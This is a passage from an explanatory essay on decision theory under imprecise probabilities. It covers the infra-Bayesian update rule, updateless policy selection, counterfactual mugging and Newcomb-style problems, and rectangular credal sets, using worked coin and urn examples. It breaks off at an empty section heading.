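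Diffractor and Vanessa prove that the translation also works in reverse. Every concave, monotone and normalized h that varies continuously with the payoffs comes from exactly one infradistribution, which consists of all pairs (m, b) such that m(f) + b is at least h(f) for every f. This is a case of Legendre–Fenchel duality, which describes a concave curve by the straight lines on or above it. Each pair corresponds to one such line. The update is easiest to state in terms of h, though it is easier to carry out on the pairs.

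### The update

Suppose the agent learns that an event Z has occurred. It can still affect its payoffs inside Z, and f now describes an option there. Outside Z, it takes the payoffs g that its policy would have produced. Write 1_Z for the function that equals 1 inside Z and 0 outside. The combined payoff function 1_Z f + (1 − 1_Z)g then pays f inside Z and g outside. The agent scores the combination with its original h and normalizes the result:

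(h|Z)(f) = [h(1_Z f + (1 − 1_Z)g) − h((1 − 1_Z)g)] / [h(1_Z + (1 − 1_Z)g) − h((1 − 1_Z)g)].

The agent updates each pair by restricting its measure m to Z and adding the expected value of g outside Z under m to its offset. It then normalizes the whole set. When an observation is merely more likely in some states than in others, as with an unreliable report of how the coin landed, the probability of the observation in each state replaces 1_Z.

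If the agent has a single distribution P, then h is the expectation under P, and the combined option is worth E_P[1_Z f] + E_P[(1 − 1_Z)g]. The term containing g occurs in all four parts of the formula and cancels, leaving E_P[1_Z f] / P(Z), the conditional expectation that Bayes' rule gives. This agent can therefore ignore the branch that didn't happen. When the set has several members, that branch adds different amounts under different members, so it can change which member is worst for a given option.

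In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) confirmed the reduction to Bayes' rule in the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. They used bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several levers with unknown chances of paying out. In four of these problems, an infra-Bayesian agent with a single a-measure behaved identically to a Bayesian agent with the same starting beliefs.

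### The coin after heads

To apply the formula to the coin, we treat a state as a coin face together with a reward rule. The agent has seen heads, and its policy was to say "tails" on tails. That part of the policy contributed 0.5 to its expected utility under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. These are the offsets before normalization. Both scales are 0.5, the probability of heads.

An option worth 0 on heads would score 0.25, and one worth 1 would score 0.75. Normalizing subtracts 0.25 from both offsets, then divides the scales and offsets by 0.5. COPY then has scale 1 and offset 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS has scale 1 and offset 0.

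| Choice on heads | Under COPY | Under REVERSE HEADS | Updated score | Original guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50/50 mixture | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "tails" with probability 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The agent now prefers "tails" to "heads", and if it can randomize, it prefers the planned 3/4 mixture to everything else. It acts as if it already held a ticket that pays 0.5 if COPY is the true rule, so it has less to fear from COPY and leans towards the word that pays under REVERSE HEADS. In the variant where saying "heads" on heads earns 0.1 under REVERSE HEADS, "heads" scores 0.1 and "tails" still scores 0.5, so the agent keeps to its plan there too.

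The update also helps if the coin lands tails. In that case, prior-by-prior updating leaves the agent indifferent among all mixtures that say "tails" at least half the time. If the agent instead keeps the off-branch value of its 3/4 mixture on heads, COPY has offset 0 and REVERSE HEADS has offset 0.5 after normalization. Saying "tails" with probability r is then worth r under COPY and 1 under REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is r, so the agent strictly prefers to say "tails" every time. An agent that updates this way has no reason to pay for a binding device or to refuse a free look at the coin.

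If the policy had been to say "heads" on tails, the offsets after seeing heads would be 0 for COPY and 0.5 for REVERSE HEADS, so "heads" would score 0.5 and "tails" would score 0. The infra-Bayesian agent thus gives up forward-looking evaluation to keep dynamic consistency, and critics will ask why an outcome that can no longer happen should count.

The two scales were equal in the coin example, but they differ in Siniscalchi's urn, where 30 of the 90 balls are amber and the rest are blue or green. Let β be the probability of blue, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Green would have paid 1. After the agent learns that the ball is not green, the distribution with blue probability β leaves a measure of 1/3 on amber and β on blue, with an offset of 2/3 − β. A bet on blue is worth β + 2/3 − β = 2/3 whatever β is, because a higher β adds as much measure to blue as it removes from the offset.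 A bet on amber is worth 1 − β, which can be as low as 1/3. The set is already normalized, and the agent bets on blue as planned.

### Why the agent keeps to its plan

In every row of the coin table, the original guarantee equals 0.25 plus 0.5 times the updated score. The general proof of dynamic consistency rests on the same relation. Write A for h((1 − 1_Z)g), the guarantee if the agent earned nothing inside Z. Write K for the denominator of the update formula, the amount by which the guarantee would rise if the agent earned 1 throughout Z instead. Rearranging the formula gives

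h(1_Z f + (1 − 1_Z)g) = A + K · (h|Z)(f).

Neither A nor K depends on f. Suppose two policies have the same payoffs g outside Z but different payoffs, f and f′, inside it. If K is positive, the first policy has the higher original guarantee exactly when f has the higher updated score. The equivalence also covers ties and mixtures, so the update preserves every comparison between such policies.

The proof is short because the updated score is the original score in different units. An agent could make the same choices without ever updating, by storing its original hypotheses and its whole policy. The a-measures are a more compact record. For each minimal point, the agent needs only a measure over what can still happen and a single number for everything else, and it can forget how that number came about.

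Consistency also holds across a series of observations. Updating on an event Y and then on Z, with the same g, gives the same result as updating once on the event that both occurred, so the order of the observations does not matter. Each update replaces f with g wherever its event fails, so f remains only where both events hold. The second normalization then cancels the shift and rescaling from the first.

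### Mixed hypotheses, and updates that fail

An agent may be able to attach probabilities to some of its uncertainty but not to all of it. It might have several infradistributions h₁, h₂ and so on as hypotheses, with prior weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. Its overall score is then the weighted average of the scores under each hypothesis. Murphy picks the worst member within every hypothesis but can't change the weights. Putting this average into the update formula gives

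h|Z = (w₁K₁ · (h₁|Z) + w₂K₂ · (h₂|Z) + …) / (w₁K₁ + w₂K₂ + …),

where each K is the denominator from that hypothesis's own update. If every hypothesis is a single distribution, K is the probability it gave to Z, and the formula is Bayes' rule for updating a prior.

For other infradistributions, K isn't quite a probability, because it depends on g. In Siniscalchi's urn, K for "not green" is 1 if green pays 1 and 1/3 if green pays 0. Diffractor and Vanessa interpret K as the amount at stake inside Z, given how things go outside it. A hypothesis therefore gains weight when it makes the agent's behaviour inside Z matter more to the guarantee, even if it didn't predict Z better.

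The update fails if K is 0 for the agent's overall h, because normalization would require dividing by zero. Suppose the agent learns that the ball from Siniscalchi's urn is blue, and its policy would have earned nothing with any other colour. Its set contains a distribution with no blue balls, under which its expected utility is 0 whatever it does on blue, so its guarantee is 0 for every choice. Diffractor and Vanessa prove that the update fails exactly when only one minimal point remains and that point has an offset but no measure. They compare this to conditioning on an event of probability zero.

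The comparison is a little generous, because a Bayesian cannot update only when all of its beliefs gave the event probability zero, whereas here nearly every distribution in the set gave blue a positive probability. The failure also depends on the payoffs. If the other colours had paid 1, K would be 2/3 and the update would be possible.

Prior weights offer some protection. Suppose the agent gives half its weight to this urn and half to an urn with exactly 30 blue balls, again earning nothing on other colours. After a blue ball, K is 0 for the first urn and 1/3 for the second, so the agent acts as if only the second existed. This is harmless for its choices, since the first urn added the same constant to every option. But a blue ball is no evidence against an urn that may hold up to 60 of them. The updated weights are therefore good for choosing actions, but we shouldn't read them as the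 agent's opinion about which hypothesis is true. If the agent had Knightian uncertainty between the two urns instead of weights, the minimum would stay at 0 despite the second urn.

Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent that combines both kinds of uncertainty. One of two levers pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, pulling the better lever also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The agent started with equal prior probabilities for which lever was better, but had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret (its shortfall from the best policy for someone who knew the true world) was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that correctly expected 99% risky worlds did equally well, while a Bayesian agent that expected only 1% had a median regret of 609.6. When 1% of worlds were risky,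 the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

These results are stronger evidence about worst-case evaluation than about the update. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with Bayesian agents, not with a worst-case agent that updates prior by prior, so the experiments don't isolate what the offset contributes. The implementation is limited to small sets of hypotheses and to problems in which the state doesn't change. Planning over several steps, where an agent could come to reject its own plan, is still future work.

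### Earlier versions of the rule

Vanessa Kosoy has said that an equivalent update rule appears in a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, who state it in terms of preferences between options, without a-measures. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) explains that the rule uses a fixed option k. After an event E, the agent ranks f above f′ exactly when it originally ranked "f if E, otherwise k" above "f′ if E, otherwise k". The choice of k would make no difference under the sure-thing principle, but it does for a worst-case agent, so each k gives a different rule. Setting k equal to g gives the infra-Bayesian ranking.

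Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured setting k to the best possible prize, which corresponds to maximum-likelihood updating. Pires describes the resulting attitude as disappointment, since the agent reasons as if anything other than E would have brought the best outcome. In Siniscalchi's urn, green pays the best prize, so the infra-Bayesian scores of 2/3 for blue and 1/3 for amber match those from keeping only the distribution with no green balls, which made "not green" certain. Maximum-likelihood updating would therefore have kept the agent to its plan with the urn, but it fails with the coin because the tails branch pays only 0.5 under REVERSE HEADS.

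Replacing k with the agent's own plan also has a precedent. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) describes a rule by Mark Machina and David Schmeidler that scores f after E by the original value of "f if E, otherwise the plan". For a worst-case agent, this is the infra-Bayesian score before normalization. Kosoy considers the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism to be the connection between imprecise probabilities and reinforcement learning, and thinks good learning algorithms matter more in practice than a good update rule.

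Hanany and Klibanoff object to the Machina–Schmeidler rule because it lacks closure, meaning that an agent can satisfy a set of axioms before an update and violate them afterwards. They argue that if the axioms were attractive before the update, it would be odd for them to stop being attractive when the agent learns something.

After heads, for example, the coin agent gives saying "tails" a score of 0.5, the same as a sure payoff of 0.5. The tie breaks when each option is mixed half and half with one that pays nothing. The mixture with "tails" pays 0 under COPY and 0.5 under REVERSE HEADS, and with the offsets it still scores 0.5. The mixture with the sure payoff always pays 0.25 and scores 0.25. Mixing two tied options with the same sure outcome should not break the tie under the certainty-independence axiom, which Gilboa and Schmeidler used in 1989 to characterize worst-case agents, so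 no credal set can represent the agent's ranking after heads.

Infra-Bayesianism restores closure by starting from the larger class of infradistributions, where updating gives another infradistribution whenever normalization succeeds. Certainty-independence holds for credal sets but not for infradistributions in general, so losing it in an update does not break any property guaranteed for all infradistributions. Whether this answers the objection depends on why one wanted the axiom. Certainty-independence is plausible for an agent with no other stake in which hypothesis is true. The coin agent effectively holds a ticket that pays under COPY, which gives it good reason to violate the axiom.

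### Keeping a credal set by dropping hypotheses

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, instead require the agent to still have a credal set after updating. They achieve a weaker form of dynamic consistency by applying Bayes' rule to only some of the original distributions. This form requires only that the plan the agent chose before updating remain at least as good as any other available plan that agrees with it outside the event.

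The agent first identifies the distributions under which its plan is the best available choice given the event. It may then keep any closed, convex set of distributions in which one of these supporting distributions is the worst case for the plan. The largest such set contains every distribution under which the plan's expected value, given the event, is at least as high as it is under the least favourable supporting distribution.

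In the coin example with trusted randomness, each distribution in the credal set puts weight w on COPY and 1 − w on REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "tails" with probability q is worth w(1 − q) + (1 − w)q. For a single distribution, the planned mixture, q = 3/4, is a best choice only at w = 1/2, where every mixture is worth 0.5. At other weights it is worth 0.75 − w/2, which is at least 0.5 when w is no more than 1/2. The largest credal set that makes the planned mixture a best worst-case choice therefore contains the distributions with w between 0 and 1/2, and excludes all those that favour COPY.

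With this set, the highest possible score is 0.5. The 3/4 mixture achieves it, but so does every mixture with at least a 1/2 chance of saying "tails", including the 50/50 mixture that would have spoiled the plan. The agent is willing to carry out its plan but no longer has a reason to prefer it. The infra-Bayesian agent, by contrast, scores the plan at 0.75 and the 50/50 mixture at 0.5.

No other choice of weights would help. Under any set of weights, the graph of the score against q consists of at most two straight lines, which meet at q = 1/2, where both rules have the same payoff. It therefore can't have its only peak at q = 3/4. The offset of 0.5 for COPY moves the meeting point to 3/4, which a credal set cannot do. Hanany and Klibanoff prove more generally that no rule producing credal sets can always keep a strict preference for the chosen plan, or always preserve the ranking of the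 plans the agent didn't choose. They doubt that consistency requires this much, since an agent reverses its plan only if it comes to prefer something else. That defence is weaker for an agent that might break ties badly, and whose designers would want to know what it will do.

Hanany and Klibanoff also show that the surviving distributions must depend on the agent's options. Their example uses the urn with 40 black balls and 80 red or yellow ones, but starts from a narrower credal set than Al-Najjar and Weinstein's. After learning that the ball is not yellow, an agent that planned to bet on black may put the probability of black between 1/2 and 4/7. An agent that planned to bet on red, because that bet would also have paid on yellow, may put it between 4/9 and 1/2. The two ranges share only the value 1/2. Adding an option that pays 19/36 on both black and red shrinks them to 19/36–4/7 and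 4/9–17/36. These ranges don't overlap, so two agents with the same starting beliefs and evidence but different plans must assign different probabilities to black.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected to this kind of dependence, but their objection applies less to the infra-Bayesian version. Before normalization, what yellow would have paid affects only the offsets, not the measures over black and red. The agent can therefore keep its record of the evidence separate from its record of the payoffs. Pires thinks a cautious agent shouldn't discard a distribution that the evidence doesn't refute, and the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to.

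Hanany and Klibanoff assume that the agent starts with its best plan, but the infra-Bayesian formula accepts any g, including the payoffs of a bad plan. Suppose that the coin agent cannot randomize and expects to say "heads" whichever face appears, which guarantees 0.25. When it sees heads, it treats its answer for tails as fixed and prefers to say "heads", since saying "tails" would lower its guarantee to 0. When it sees tails, it treats its answer for heads as fixed, and both words guarantee 0.25, so it has no reason to switch. Always saying "tails" would guarantee 0.5, but the agent can reach that plan only by changing both answers at once.

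## The updateless view: choose a whole policy once

An infra-Bayesian agent can get stuck with a bad plan because it reconsiders one answer while holding the others fixed. An updateless agent instead compares complete policies, chooses the one with the highest guarantee over its original set of hypotheses, and takes the action that policy prescribes for each observation. It never updates the set, so it never forms a later ranking that could conflict with the original one.

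Philosophers and economists developed part of this idea in the 1980s to defend agents that violate the independence axiom. Contributors to the online forum LessWrong came to it in 2009 while working out how an AI should choose when others can predict what it will do.

### Keeping to a plan without a binding device

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the story of Ulysses to describe three ways of handling a series of decisions. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and then sail home, but he knows their song will make him want to stay. A naive chooser starts whichever plan looks best now without considering whether it will follow through, so a naive Ulysses sails past unrestrained and never gets home. A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan they leave open, so a sophisticated Ulysses has the crew tie him to the mast. A resolute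 chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it.

Suppose the coin agent has trusted randomness and updates prior by prior. A naive agent abandons its planned 3/4 mixture when it sees heads. A sophisticated agent foresees this and pays for a device that prevents it. A resolute agent carries out the mixture without a device.

Edward McClennen, who defended resolute choice in a 1990 book, argues that it protects an agent from its own changes of mind with less loss than sophisticated choice does. The coin example supports this when a device is for sale. The resolute agent and the agent with the device both play the 3/4 mixture after heads, but the agent with the device has paid a fee, so the resolute agent is better off both before and after the toss. The argument is weaker when there is no device, because the later self scores the 50/50 mixture above the plan and has no reason of its own to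 carry the plan out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against one's preferences to complete an old plan seems to defy the notion of preference. An agent that cares about honouring commitments should include that in its description of the outcomes, and it will then prefer to keep to the plan. The encyclopedia suggests that defenders of resolute choice may be thinking of problems in which the agent does not really choose at the later "choice points".

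This objection has force against an agent that updates its beliefs, forms a new ranking and then overrides it. An updateless agent ranks only policies, and its action after heads follows from that single ranking. One can still object that the agent should have updated instead of staying bound to its starting point of view, but that is different from objecting that it acts against its own preference.

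### Choosing a rule from inputs to outputs

A resolute agent needs an earlier plan to keep to. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) removes this requirement by describing the agent as a program, S, that takes an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is also a program, or a list of programs if the agent is unsure which world it is in, and these programs run S at various points. S chooses its output by working out what would happen in these world programs if it returned one output on X rather than another.

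This procedure does not use Bayes' rule. Possible worlds that never run S on the input X and contain nothing that depends on its answer add the same amount to the value of every option, so the agent can ignore them without setting their probabilities to zero. But a world in which somebody predicts what S would do on X still counts, even if S never receives X there.

An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time, and before each draw the program states a probability that the ball will be red, earning a logarithmic score for accuracy. Under the policy with the best average score, the program always states the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, as a Bayesian would. But the agent never revises the beliefs it uses to compare policies.

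The 2009 version chose an output only for the input it had received, and Dai found a flaw in it the following year. Suppose Omega copies the agent, labels the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to pick A or B. Each copy gets $10 if their letters differ and nothing if they match. Copy 1 has to judge what its choice of A implies about the other copy's choice. If it concludes that they will choose alike, it expects nothing from either letter. If it concludes that they will choose differently, it expects $10 from either letter, and both copies may pick A.

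Dai's solution was to search over complete rules. Of the four possible rules, "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" both win, and two copies of the same program will break the tie between them in the same way. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a rule f as

EU(f) = the sum, over all E, of M(f, E) · U(E),

where E is a complete course of events, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The agent can do this calculation before it looks at its input, and afterwards it only needs to look up what the best rule prescribes.

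Dai called expected utility a placeholder for handling uncertainty about mathematics, so the updateless part of the theory doesn't depend on expected utility. An agent with a credal set can score each policy by its guarantee, the lowest expected utility over the original set, and follow the policy with the highest guarantee. With the coin, it always says "tails", or plays the 3/4 mixture on heads if it has trusted randomness. In either case it gains nothing from a binding device, because no other policy has a higher guarantee.

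### Paying for a coin that landed the wrong way

Policy-level choice looks strangest in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to March, five months before Dai's post. Omega tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. Omega is honest and predicts perfectly, and the two will never meet again.

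Now that the coin has landed, paying only loses the agent $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it could not have bound itself in advance and has no earlier plan to follow resolutely. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy that would have been best from the start, even if it never considered the question then. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents that use either of the two most common decision theories, which judge an act by what it causes or by what it is evidence for, refuse to pay Omega but would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

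Now suppose the agent doesn't know that the coin is fair and thinks the chance of heads, p, could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. A policy of paying is worth

10,000p − 100(1 − p) = 10,100p − 100

dollars, which is lowest at p = 0.3. Paying therefore guarantees $2,930, while refusing guarantees $0, so the updateless worst-case agent pays. Updating prior by prior would make it refuse. Once it has seen tails, every distribution in its set gives tails a probability of 1, and paying loses $100 under all of them.

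The two policies are equally good when p = 1/101, or about 0.99%. If the agent's initial credal set includes any lower value of p, refusing has the higher guarantee. An agent that knew nothing about the coin would refuse, because its credal set would include p = 0, where paying loses $100. Being updateless therefore doesn't commit a worst-case agent to paying.

The answer also depends on which predictors the agent initially thought it might meet. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a being called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. No-mega seems far-fetched, but so does Omega. Suppose the agent initially expects to meet No-mega with probability x and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega then guarantees 2,930(1 − x) dollars and refusing guarantees 10,000x, so paying is better only if x is below about 0.23. This threshold still applies to the original x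 after Omega appears, because an updateless agent doesn't revise x.

A symmetrical version of the game gives a clearer case for choosing a whole policy. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other face. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while one that considers only the present toss refuses and gets nothing. The gain doesn't depend on the probability of heads, so an agent that always pays is guaranteed $9,900 even if it knows nothing about the coin.

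### Worlds that respond to a policy

An infra-Bayesian agent also keeps track of the branch that didn't happen, but the simplest form of its update leads it to wrongly refuse to pay Omega, because it treats the payoffs on that branch as fixed. Suppose the agent expects to pay and records $10,000 as its payoff on heads. After tails, it compares 10,000p − 100(1 − p) for paying with 10,000p for refusing. At p = 0.3 these are $2,930 and $3,000, so it refuses. But Omega gives the $10,000 only to agents that pay on tails, so the agent shouldn't have counted it in the value of refusing.

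Diffractor and Vanessa handle this with belief functions. A belief function assigns each policy a set of a-measures over histories, which are complete sequences of actions and observations. The agent scores a policy by the worst member of its set. Here, the set for paying contains one member for each p, in which the agent gains $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails. In the set for refusing, the agent gets $0 on either face.

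After tails, the agent updates each policy's set. Paying leaves a measure of 1 − p on tails and an offset of 10,000p, while refusing leaves the same measure and an offset of 0. The worst-case values are again $2,930 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent pays. Diffractor and Vanessa normalize all the sets of a belief function together, because rescaling each one separately would distort comparisons between policies.

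They prove that this agrees with policy-level worst-case evaluation in general. Any set of environments that may respond to the agent's policy defines a belief function, which assigns to each policy the histories it could produce in those environments. The policy that scores best under this belief function is the one with the highest guarantee over the original set. If the set has only one environment, this is Dai's theory with ordinary expected utility.

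The proof requires that changing what the policy does in the distant future have little effect on what happens now. For example, suppose the agent plays a game every day. The theorem applies if Omega rewards the agent today on the condition that it will cooperate for the next 100 days, but not if the condition is that it will cooperate forever, because then a single defection in the remote future would change today's reward.

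Most learning algorithms, however, assume an environment that depends on the agent's actions but not on the policy behind them. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore translate belief functions into sets of ordinary environments, using what they call the Nirvana trick. They replace Omega with several environments, each containing a fixed prediction of the agent's policy. If the agent acts against the prediction in its environment, it goes to Nirvana, an imaginary state with infinite reward. Murphy chooses the environment to minimize the agent's expected reward, so it never picks one where the agent has any chance of reaching Nirvana.

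| Agent's policy | Omega predicted that it would pay | Omega predicted that it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | 10,100p − 100 | Nirvana if tails |
| Refuse on tails | Nirvana if tails | 0 |

Tails has a probability of at least 0.3, so Murphy avoids both cells that contain Nirvana, which leaves only the correct predictions. The agent's guarantee is $2,930 if it pays and $0 if it refuses, the same as with the belief function, even though none of these environments has access to its policy.

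The Nirvana trick relies on an infinite reward that nobody ever collects. This looks like a hack, and Diffractor and Vanessa acknowledge that it complicates the mathematics. Diffractor later found a better justification for it. If the agent starts with a hypothesis about the whole world, including itself, the most obvious way to turn this into a hypothesis about what follows from its policy produces the Nirvana trick automatically.

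### Predictions the agent cannot refute

The translation works only if the agent has some chance of showing that a false prediction is false. Diffractor and Vanessa express this as a condition on belief functions called pseudocausality. If the set for one policy contains a distribution over histories, and a second policy would act identically in every history that has positive probability under that distribution, then the set for the second policy must also contain the distribution. The two policies differ only in situations that never arise, so an environment that depends on actions but not on policies behaves the same way under both.

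Counterfactual mugging satisfies the condition. When tails has a positive probability, every distribution for the refusing policy includes histories in which the agent refuses, which a paying agent could not have produced, so none of these distributions has to be added to the set for paying. The condition would fail if the agent allowed for a coin that always lands heads. A paying agent that Omega wrongly predicted would refuse would then see heads, receive nothing and never be asked to pay. The condition would require adding this outcome to the set for paying, and the guarantee would drop to $0.

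Newcomb's problem in its usual form also passes. Omega puts $100 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. If it predicts that the agent will also take an open box containing $1, it leaves the closed box empty. The agent faces this choice whatever Omega predicts, so it can always contradict a false prediction.

Transparent Newcomb fails the pseudocausality condition if Omega predicts perfectly. The agent can see into both boxes, and Omega fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. If Omega predicts correctly, a policy of taking only the large box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty earns $100, while always taking both earns $1. An agent that always takes both will find the large box empty and take both. An agent with the better policy would also take both on finding the large box empty, so pseudocausality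 adds this history to the better policy's set. Both policies now guarantee $1, and the agent has no reason to prefer the one that would earn $100.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. A driver finds the agent stranded in a desert and will take it to the city only if he predicts that it will pay on arrival. If he wrongly predicts that it won't pay, the agent dies in the desert and can't show that the prediction was wrong. In both problems, the agent accepts a loss in a good situation so that the situation can arise, and a false prediction keeps the agent out of it. The condition causes no trouble when the agent accepts a loss in a bad situation to prevent that situation from arising. For example, a blackmailer might threaten only people he expects to give in. If he wrongly expects the agent to give in, he makes the threat, and the agent can refuse.

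In transparent Newcomb, the agent chooses the better policy if Omega has a small chance of error. Suppose Omega fills or empties the large box contrary to its prediction 1% of the time. When Omega predicts the agent's policy correctly, the better policy earns 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1 = $99.01, and always taking both boxes earns 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both, the large box is still full 1% of the time, and the agent can contradict the prediction and reach Nirvana. Murphy avoids this environment, so the better policy has the higher worst-case value.

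This depends on Nirvana being infinitely good. If it were worth only the highest payoff in the game, $101, the better policy's expected payoff under the false prediction would be 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2, and the two policies would tie again. Diffractor and Vanessa point out that finite Nirvana makes the theory more elegant but cannot rule out false predictions that the agent would rarely get to test.

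Gelb later treats these problems in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, using measures whose total can be less than 1. When the agent acts against a prediction, the measure on that history disappears. The agent minimizes losses, so missing measure counts as no loss and is a finite form of Nirvana. The agent also meets each problem repeatedly, which makes rare errors more useful. With a 1% error rate, an agent that Omega keeps misjudging has about a 63% chance of contradicting the prediction at least once in 100 rounds.

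For perfect predictors, Diffractor and Vanessa also let an event count as possible even though its probability is smaller than any positive number. An infinite reward attached to such an event still deters Murphy. Alternatively, the agent can skip the translation and use the belief function directly, since a belief function can describe transparent Newcomb whether or not it is pseudocausal. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore handle these problems unless its hypotheses must all be sets of ordinary environments. Practical algorithms seem most likely for agents with that restriction.

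### Two answers that support each other

With belief functions, the same policy is best under both designs, but an infra-Bayesian update still takes the agent's behaviour on other branches as given. An agent that always says "heads" in the coin example can therefore keep doing so, although this guarantees only 0.25, because changing its answer on heads alone would lower the guarantee and changing its answer on tails alone would leave the guarantee the same.

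A better rule for breaking the tie on tails would not help the agent if the payoffs were slightly different. With the current payoffs, switching to "tails" there would also make "tails" the better answer on heads. But suppose that REVERSE HEADS gives 0.6 rather than 0.5 for saying "heads" when the coin shows tails.

| Word on heads | Word on tails | Under COPY | Under REVERSE HEADS | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
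| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

An agent that expects to say "heads" on both faces now strictly prefers to keep each answer if the other stays fixed. Changing only the answer on heads would lower its guarantee from 0.3 to 0, and changing only the answer on tails would lower it to 0.25. Changing both would raise it to 0.5. An updateless agent finds this improvement because it compares all four policies.

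Trusted randomness doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent says "heads" on tails, its best answer on heads is to say "tails" with probability 0.2, which makes its expected utility 0.4 under both reward rules. Given that mixture, saying "tails" more often on tails would help under COPY but hurt under REVERSE HEADS, so the guarantee would fall. The agent therefore can't improve on 0.4 by changing one answer at a time, although using the 3/4 mixture on heads and saying "tails" on tails would guarantee 0.625.

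A precise agent cannot get stuck like this with the coin, because it can choose the best answer on each face separately. Precise agents do get stuck this way when one payoff depends on several answers, as in Dai's game with the copies. If both copies expect to choose A on "1" and B on "2", neither has a reason to change. They could both keep to this rule even in a version of the game that paid more for the opposite choices.

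This does not contradict the theorem that infra-Bayesian updates are dynamically consistent. The theorem covers policies that differ only after the observation, and the agent's earlier self agrees with every such comparison. But the earlier self can also compare policies that differ on both faces. Before the toss, an agent that cannot randomize and expects to say "heads" throughout would accept a loss of up to 0.2 to be replaced by one that always says "tails", so it is not reflectively stable, even though it is dynamically consistent at every branch.

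Diffractor and Vanessa define an optimal infra-Bayesian agent as one whose policy has the highest score under its starting hypotheses. If it knows that policy and updates accordingly, it acts the same as an updateless agent, except where the policy leaves ties to break. They describe knowing one's whole policy in advance as a theoretical gold standard that real agents won't meet. Real agents fall short because there are so many policies. If an agent sees ten coin tosses and says one of two words after each, it can face 2,046 different situations, which gives 2 to the power of 2,046 deterministic policies. An agent that can't search them all has to improve its answers a few at a time, and it may stop at a policy like saying "heads" whichever face comes up.

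## The view that an agent should only look forward

Infra-Bayesian and updateless agents both keep to their plans by taking account of payoffs they can no longer receive. Many economists prefer that an agent judge each option only by what can still happen. They think an agent with a credal set can do this as long as something else prevents or manages the conflict between its earlier and later selves.

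Forward-looking evaluation also makes planning easier. An agent with ten coin tosses to answer cannot search all its policies, but if it can judge each situation separately, it can start with the last toss and work backwards, comparing two words in each of 2,046 situations. This method is called backward induction. For a worst-case agent, however, it may not produce the plan with the best guarantee.

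### Sets that contain every combination

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, worked out when the two plans agree. Suppose the agent will learn whether an event F has occurred. Its credal set C is rectangular if, for any members P, Q and R, it also contains the distribution

P(F) · Q(· | F) + P(not F) · R(· | not F).

This distribution takes the probability of F from P, the beliefs after F from Q, and the beliefs after "not F" from R. If the agent will make several observations, the same condition must hold at every step.

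Backward induction scores an option by finding its worst case after each observation and then averaging those worst cases, using the least favourable probability of F:

the minimum, over all P in C, of P(F) · v(F) + P(not F) · v(not F),

where v(F) is the option's lowest expected utility given F, and v(not F) is its lowest given "not F". This can be less than the option's worst case over C, because the two minimums may come from different members. In a rectangular set, the combination of those members is itself a member, so the two scores are equal.

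Dynamic consistency follows. If two plans differ only when F occurs, and every member gives F a positive probability, the plan with the higher v(F) also has the higher score at the start. The agent can therefore maximize separately after each observation, as a precise agent always can.

Epstein and Schneider also prove the converse. If a forward-looking agent uses worst-case evaluation at every stage, considers every observation possible and is dynamically consistent, its set of priors must be rectangular and it must update prior by prior. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2026) extends the condition beyond worst-case agents. In this version, a plan's value today must equal the value today of what the plan will be worth tomorrow.

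Some credal sets are already rectangular. Suppose a quantity rises or falls by 1 at each step, and the agent thinks the probability of a rise could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and could differ between steps. The worst case after a rise doesn't limit the worst case after a fall, so the agent is dynamically consistent without having to change its credal set.

### What the coin agent pays

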